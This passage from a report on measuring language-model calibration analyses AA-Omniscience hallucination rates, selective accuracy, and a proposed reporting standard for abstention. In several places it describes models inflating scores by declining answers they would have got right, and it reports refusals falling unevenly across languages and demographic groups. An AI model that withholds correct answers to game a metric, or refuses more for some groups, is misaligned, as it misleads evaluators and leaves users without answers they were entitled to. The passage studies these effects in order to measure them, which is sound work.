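The same calculation works for other models. The table's accuracies and rates come from the paper, except the rate for Claude 4.1 Opus, which comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The announcement gives Haiku's rate as both 28% and 26%, and the paper gives it as 26%. The last two columns leave out partial answers.

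| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's, but the two models had similar error rates on the questions they answered. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it declined to answer much more often. It was almost certainly the model that attempted only 42% of the questions, since its right and wrong answers add up to 38% and partial answers could easily account for the other 4 percentage points.

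Without partial answers, the hallucination rate can be written in terms of coverage φ and selective accuracy a:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\varphi(1-a)}{1-\varphi a}$$

When the rate is calculated as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals, a model can lower it by withholding right answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 wrong, a rate of 100%. If it instead declines 250 of the questions it would have got right, its rate falls to 500 out of 750, or 67%, while its selective accuracy falls from 50% to 33%.

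Learning more can raise a model's rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it gets wrong or declines. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong and declines 400, a rate of 20%. If it learns the answers to 300 of the 400 and nothing else changes, its rate rises to 100 out of 200, or 50%, even though users get 300 more right answers and no more wrong ones.

The rate is a useful measure of how often a model makes something up when it doesn't give the right answer. It resembles one minus the error capture rate from the I-CALM experiments, but it is calculated without forced guesses, so a model gets credit for every question it declines, including those it would have got right.

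### A one-billion-parameter model with the lowest rate

By September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, at 1%. The model has about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Models that behave very differently can have the same rate of 1%. A model that got 40% of the questions right, got 0.6% wrong and declined the rest would have this rate and a selective accuracy above 98%. A model that got 2% right, got about 1% wrong and declined 97% would also have this rate, but its selective accuracy would be about 67%.

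MiniCPM5-1B was not among the three models with the highest net scores on the page, the lowest of which was 43. With so few wrong answers, its net score must have been almost the same as its accuracy, so it got at most about 44% of the questions right and gave no full answer to most of the others. Its accuracy was probably far lower, because Jackson and colleagues found that smaller open models tend to be able to answer fewer of the questions correctly. The most likely explanation for its first place is that it declined almost everything.

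### The leading models in versions 1 and 1.1

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark in October 2026. The words in brackets give the setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

| Measure | Version 1, September 2026 | Version 1.1, start of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest net score | GPT-6 Astra (high), 44 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 |
| Highest accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 67% | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% |
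| Lowest hallucination rate | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% |

The two columns are not comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. However, Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46.

There is little sign that developers have trained models on the 10% of questions that are public, including on which ones to decline. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

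The leading models in version 1.1 have very different hallucination rates. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, more than any other model, but its net score was 46, so it got 22% wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. When they gave a definite answer, Fable was right about 76% of the time and Carbon about 93%.

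Carbon's lead in net score depends on the size of the penalty. With the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest, Fable would score 57 and Carbon about 56, effectively a tie. With no penalty, Fable would be nine points ahead.

Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate than Carbon, but it wasn't among the top three for net score. It can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly. Someone who picked a model by hallucination rate alone would choose Argon and give up at least nine correct answers per hundred questions to avoid at most about three wrong ones.

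### One set of results, different winners

Which model scores higher can depend on the measure, even when the questions and responses are the same. The table applies AA-Omniscience's formulas to two models' results on SimpleQA Verified. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 55.3% | 19.2% | Gemini |
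| Right, of attempts | 55.9% | 54.1% | Nearly equal |
| F-score | 55.6% | 28.3% | Gemini |
| Net score | 12 | 3 | Gemini |
| Hallucination rate | 98% | 20% | Claude |

If Claude had answered every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 19% to 84%. It is reasonable to assume that its guesses on the questions it declined would have been no more accurate than the answers it gave, which lowers the upper limit to 54%, just below Gemini's score. Gemini therefore probably knew more of the answers, but its lead could have been anywhere from one point to 36.

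The figures in the table also can't show how well Claude chose which questions to decline. They would be the same whether it would have got 54% of the declined questions right, which would mean it was declining more or less at random, or only 5%, which would mean it was choosing well.

### What the counts can show

Counts of right, wrong and declined answers are good evidence of how a model behaves. A user who asks Fable and Carbon similar questions under similar instructions should expect many more wrong answers and fewer refusals from Fable. These counts may be all someone needs to choose a model.

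Refusal counts are much weaker evidence about calibration, although evaluators sometimes describe them as calibration. Jackson and colleagues attribute Claude 4.1 Opus's first place at launch to its "stronger calibration", but AA-Omniscience collects no probabilities, so it can't test calibration in the usual sense. Wei and colleagues use "calibration" only for the runs that measure confidence.

There are several possible reasons Carbon gave fewer wrong answers. It might be better at telling which of its answers are wrong. It might have equally good confidence estimates but require more confidence before it answers. Or it might take the instruction to admit ignorance more literally.

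The published counts don't show whether Fable could match Carbon by being more cautious. Suppose Fable withheld the answers it was least sure of until it attempted only as many questions as Carbon. It would withhold answers to about 27% of the test, and it would match Carbon exactly if about 65% of those answers were wrong. Only about 24% of Fable's answers are wrong overall, so its confidence would have to separate its errors from its correct answers fairly well. Many models manage something like this in the experiments with thresholds and forced guesses.

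Differences in knowledge complicate the comparison further. Fable got more questions right, so the questions it missed are probably harder on average than the ones Carbon missed or declined, and plausible mistakes on them may be hard to notice. An evaluator could compare the two models on the same questions by making them guess instead of declining.

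## How to report calibration when a model may abstain

If an evaluator makes a model guess on the questions it declined, the model will have several calibration scores, which readers can easily confuse. The table lists what to publish and the mistake each item prevents.

| Report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Coverage beside every calibration figure | Crediting better confidence estimates when the model only answered fewer questions |
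| Counts of right, wrong and declined answers | Mistaking a low hallucination rate for a low error rate among answers |
| Refusals split by kind | Counting a copyright refusal or an unreadable reply as caution |
| ECE on answered, declined and all questions, with the same bins | Missing bad confidence estimates on the declined questions |
| Comparisons at equal coverage | Rating a model better at choosing questions because it declines more of them |
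| The full prompt and the penalty for errors | Treating the effect of an instruction as a property of the model |
| Confidence intervals | Reading chance differences in a small answered subset as real |
| Results by difficulty, subject and user group | Overlooking people who get fewer answers, or worse ones |

### Collecting the data

The evaluator needs two runs. In the first, the model must answer every question and state its confidence. In the second, it gets the same questions in fresh conversations and may decline. The evaluator uses the second run to sort the questions into answered and declined, and calculates all three ECE figures from the answers and confidence in the first. Since all three figures come from the same prompt, differences between them can't be due to prompt wording.

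The evaluator should also publish the ECE of the answers from the second run, because those are the answers users would see. If it differs much from the first run's ECE on the same questions, the prompt has changed the model's answers or its confidence, and the forced results are weaker evidence about how the model behaves when it may decline.

Separating refusals by kind can show which ones reflect uncertainty. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. The model gave no usable label for half of them, explicitly refusing for 21% of voters and answering "Unknown" for 29%. Only the "Unknown" answers look like uncertainty. *JMed48k*, the Japanese medical benchmark, separates refusals, unreadable replies and missing outputs. It also uses forced guesses, which don't count toward the main score, to check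 whether refusals reflect uncertainty.

The measured abstention rate can also depend on the rule for recognising an abstention. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) graded one open reasoning model's replies in two ways. A language model grader counted 20% of them as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%. Moon advises evaluators to state their rule and repeat the main comparisons with a second one.

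Moon's main experiment shows why the prompt belongs in the report. Twelve versions of small open models answered factual questions under a stated confidence threshold of 75%. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so someone who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that the models were following the threshold.

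Moon therefore proposes reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it answers. The second is simple to test, because a model whose confidence stays the same should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, one model showed this kind of inconsistency on 40% of the questions.

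Terven and colleagues compute intervals with a paired bootstrap. They draw questions at random with replacement, compute both systems' scores on the same draw, and repeat this 10,000 times to see how much the difference varies. Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias of ECE in small samples, so the evaluator should also report average confidence minus accuracy, with an interval. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recommends against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 answers.

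### A sample report

In the earlier 1,000-question example, the model answers 600 questions with 0.9 confidence and gets 90% right, and answers the other 400 with 0.7 confidence and gets 30% right. Its ECE over all 1,000 is 0.16. Suppose a new prompt then tells it to answer only if it is more than 75% sure, because a wrong answer loses three points. It declines the 400 questions, all because of uncertainty, and coverage falls to 60%.

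| | Answered | Declined, then forced | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Right | 540 | 120 | 660 |
| Wrong | 60 | 280 | 340 |
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 90% (87–92%) | 30% (26–35%) | 66% (63–69%) |
| Average confidence | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The model chose its questions well, but its probabilities did not improve. ECE fell from 0.16 to 0 on the answered questions but is still 0.16 on the whole test. The model declined 280 of the 340 questions it would have got wrong (82%, interval 78–86%) and answered 540 of the 660 it would have got right (82%, interval 79–85%). Its score under the stated penalty rose from −0.36 to 0.36 points per question.

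A measured gap of zero between confidence and accuracy needs an uncertainty interval too. If a model gives 600 answers at 0.9 confidence and 90% are correct, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 92%, so it may be slightly overconfident or underconfident.

A breakdown by subject could change how useful the model looks. Suppose half of the questions are about history and half about law.

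| | History | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 30% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 90% | 90% |
| ECE on answered questions | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 84% | 48% |
| Right answers withheld | 15 of 420 (4%) | 105 of 240 (44%) |

The answers the model gives are equally good in both subjects, but it declines most legal questions, including almost half of those it would have answered correctly.

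The next table shows how a summary of these results could claim too much.

| Overclaims | What the data support |
|---|---|
| The new prompt improved calibration. | ECE on answered questions fell from 0.16 to 0 as coverage fell from 100% to 60%. ECE on all questions stayed at 0.16. |
| The model is 90% accurate. | The model was right on 90% of the questions it answered. It answered 60% of the test. |
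| The model knows what it doesn't know. | The model declined 82% of the questions it got wrong when forced to answer, and 18% of those it got right. |
| Users can trust the model's confidence. | Confidence matched accuracy on the answered questions. On the declined ones it was 40 points too high. |
| The model works equally well for history and law. | Its answers were equally accurate in both subjects, but it answered 90% of the history questions and 30% of the law questions. |

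### Comparing models on questions they both answered

When two models decline different questions, scoring them only on the questions both answered removes some of the unfairness in comparing them. Pipal and colleagues compared Haiku with pyethnicity, an older program that was trained on voter files and labels every name. Haiku was right on 89.3% of the voters it labelled, and pyethnicity was right on 78.5% of all the voters. But pyethnicity was right on 90.0% of the voters Haiku labelled, so Haiku's apparent lead of 11 points came from labelling easier names.

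But Haiku had still chosen those names. When pyethnicity also chose, labelling only the half it was most confident about, it was right 94.1% of the time. That put it about five percentage points ahead of Haiku at equal coverage, although the two had appeared tied on the names Haiku chose.

The bias can also favour the model that chose which questions to answer. Suppose Models A and B would each get 700 of 1,000 questions right if they answered them all, and always state 70% confidence, so both are perfectly calibrated. Their errors are unrelated. B answers every question, while A declines 300, of which it would have got 240 wrong. On the 700 questions both answered, A gets 640 right and B gets about 490.

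| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy, questions both answered | 91% | 70% |
| ECE, all questions | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, questions both answered | 0.21 | 0 |

On this shared set, A seems much more accurate than B and much worse calibrated, but neither is true of the whole test. The shared set leaves out A's worst questions but not B's. The distortion is smaller with real models because the same questions tend to be hard for all of them. For example, Pyethnicity's accuracy rose by more than 11 points on the names Haiku chose.

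The shared set can also change when an evaluator adds another model, so a comparison between two models can depend on which others are on the leaderboard. Results on the shared set are a useful check for whether one model answered easier questions. The evaluator should report the size of the set and limit any conclusion to it, because a conclusion about the whole test requires making every model answer every question.

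### Differences between groups

Abstention can help most people but do little for some groups, or harm them. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained image and text classifiers on five datasets with misleading shortcuts. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with fluid around a lung often had a chest tube. A classifier that relies on the tube will miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been treated yet.

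As the classifiers abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy on the worst group did not always rise. It fell on a set of celebrity photographs, where gender was a misleading clue to hair colour. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when coverage dropped to 50%. But accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

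Withholding low-confidence answers raises a group's accuracy only if it removes a larger share of the group's wrong answers than of its right ones. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can be confident in its wrong answers about a group and withhold its right ones. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the classifiers to be about equally accurate across groups. That training requires data on group membership, which developers often lack.

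With recent language models, people also get answers less often in some languages than in others. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The models had to choose the user's intention from 59 options, and the system accepted a choice only if the model's confidence was at least 90%. It accepted the choices of OpenAI's gpt-6-luna for 59% of the requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. All three models had their highest coverage in English.

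Lower accuracy in other languages explains only part of this. Even when a model chose correctly in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. The problem would not have shown up in the usual scores. For gpt-6-luna, ECE in every other language was within 1.8 points of ECE in English, and for all three models, at most 8.2% of the accepted choices were wrong in any language. Yao and colleagues recommend reporting coverage for each language at the threshold the system will use.

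In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) set a separate threshold for each language to give a 5% error rate in every language, but coverage in English was still 17 to 19 points above the average for the others. Adding random noise to a confidence score can even out coverage, but it makes the score worse at finding errors. Sahoo et al. therefore recommend judging each group's coverage and selective risk together, and comparing any proposed fix with what noise alone would achieve.

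Uneven refusals also distort research that uses a model's answers. Haiku disproportionately labeled older Black voters "Unknown". Using its labels, Pipal and colleagues overestimated the 4.3-year age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years. Refusals on policy grounds can be uneven too. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal rates varied with the demographic group a request concerned. Heavy abstention can also make a model look fair. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), near-zero scores on one bias measure may only reflect how often the models declined to answer.

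Reports should break calibration down by question difficulty, because calibration changes with it. Moore (2026) tested 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and found them more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A model that learns to decline hard questions could therefore go from overconfident to underconfident on the questions it answers, even if its confidence estimate for each question stays the same.

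Evaluators should not define difficulty by the model's own confidence. Salem and colleagues initially did this, so their "hard" group necessarily consisted of low-confidence questions. When they repeated the test using another model's scores to measure difficulty, a single threshold for all questions still exceeded the error limit.

### Proposals for a reporting standard

In September 2026, Ravikumar proposed that benchmarks score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, publish abstention rates, break results down by difficulty or subject, and report ECE or Brier scores alongside accuracy. Ravikumar also wants leaderboards to show results for a range of error penalties, since a wrong answer does more harm in medicine than in creative writing.

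Ravikumar rescored eight models' published results on SimpleQA to show that the penalty matters. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, o1-preview came first and Claude 3 Sonnet fourth. With two points, Claude 3 Sonnet came first and o1-preview fifth, a change that readers would miss if the ranking were reported at only one penalty. A model that declined every question would have beaten all eight at both penalties.

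The proposal is weakest on calibration. Ravikumar would compute it on the questions a model chose to answer, and notes that these figures are strictly comparable only when coverage is equal. But equal coverage isn't enough to make them comparable. If the model in the sample report had stated 30% confidence on the 400 hard questions instead of 70%, its confidence would have been reliable on the whole test. It would still have declined those questions, though, so its reported coverage and ECE of 0 would have been the same.

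Ravikumar also calls for a fairness audit, which would report each group's abstention rate together with its accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty. The idea is to separate a model that declines because it lacks knowledge from one that declines too readily for a particular group. Accuracy on attempted questions can't always do this. In the history and law example it is 90% in both subjects, though the model withholds far more right answers in law. Yao and colleagues use a better measure:

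$$\text{right but withheld} = \text{overall accuracy} - \text{coverage} \times \text{selective accuracy}$$

This gives 3% of all history questions and 21% of all law questions. For gpt-6-luna, it was 22% of requests in English and 32% in Swahili. An evaluator can calculate overall accuracy only if they can see the answers the system withheld.

Other proposals together supply most of the procedure above. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty, and Moon's results show why evaluators should then check that the model responds to it. Zhang and colleagues compare models at equal coverage, and Zong and colleagues report ECE both for answered questions and for all questions.

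A standard for reporting calibration is easiest to apply to short questions with a single right answer. Ravikumar excludes long texts and multi-step tasks, where a model may be confident in some claims and not in others. The standard also depends on a reliable answer key. One audit cited by Ravikumar found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions, and a model that sensibly declines a faulty question gets no credit for declining.

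### What the extra work costs

Forcing an answer to every question doubles the number of runs, and testing five penalties adds more. These runs are cheap when prompts are short. Pipal and colleagues paid about $28 to have two commercial models each process roughly 40,000 names. Models that reason at length before each answer cost much more.

An evaluator can save money by forcing answers to only a random sample of the declined questions. In the example, a sample of 100 from the 400 would estimate the model's accuracy on them to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 30% accuracy from the 70% implied by its confidence. The sample needs to be random because the model's accuracy on the questions that are easiest to grade may differ from its accuracy on the rest.

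Some closed models will refuse again. The evaluator should count these second refusals separately and calculate overall accuracy twice, once with all of them counted as wrong and once with all of them counted as right. If 40 of the 400 questions still have no answer and the model gets 108 of the other 360 right, its overall accuracy is between 64.8% and 68.8%.

If the model will not guess at all, the evaluator should report bounds for the whole test and limit any claim about calibration to the answered questions. In the sample report, the evaluator would write, "Confidence matched accuracy on the 600 questions the model answered. ECE on the full test could be anywhere from 0 to 0.40."

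Some readers will want one number. If they are choosing a system to use, the best number is the score under a stated penalty that matches how serious errors are for them. This score is 0.36 in the sample report. It does not measure calibration, and it means little without the penalty. ECE on all questions, 0.16 in the sample report, is better for readers who want to know about the confidence estimates. It stays the same if the model declines different questions, as long as the forced answers don't change.

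### If there is room for only three items

The first item to keep in a report is the number of questions the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined. Readers can use these counts to calculate coverage, selective accuracy, the score under any penalty and the bounds on overall accuracy, with approximate confidence intervals.

The second thing to report is ECE, calculated separately for answered questions, declined questions and all questions, because the number of refusals doesn't show whether the confidence estimates improved. If the model won't guess on questions it declines, researchers should instead report ECE on the answered questions, label it as such, and include bounds.

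The third thing to report is the exact prompt, including any penalty it states for errors. A single line in the prompt can change how many questions a model answers, and nobody can repeat the test without the exact wording.

Leaving out the results by group loses the most information, because nobody can recover them from totals. Evaluators can largely avoid this loss by publishing a file that lists, for each question, its subject, the model's answer and confidence, the grade, and whether the model declined to answer. Other researchers could then calculate the missing breakdowns and compare models at equal coverage.
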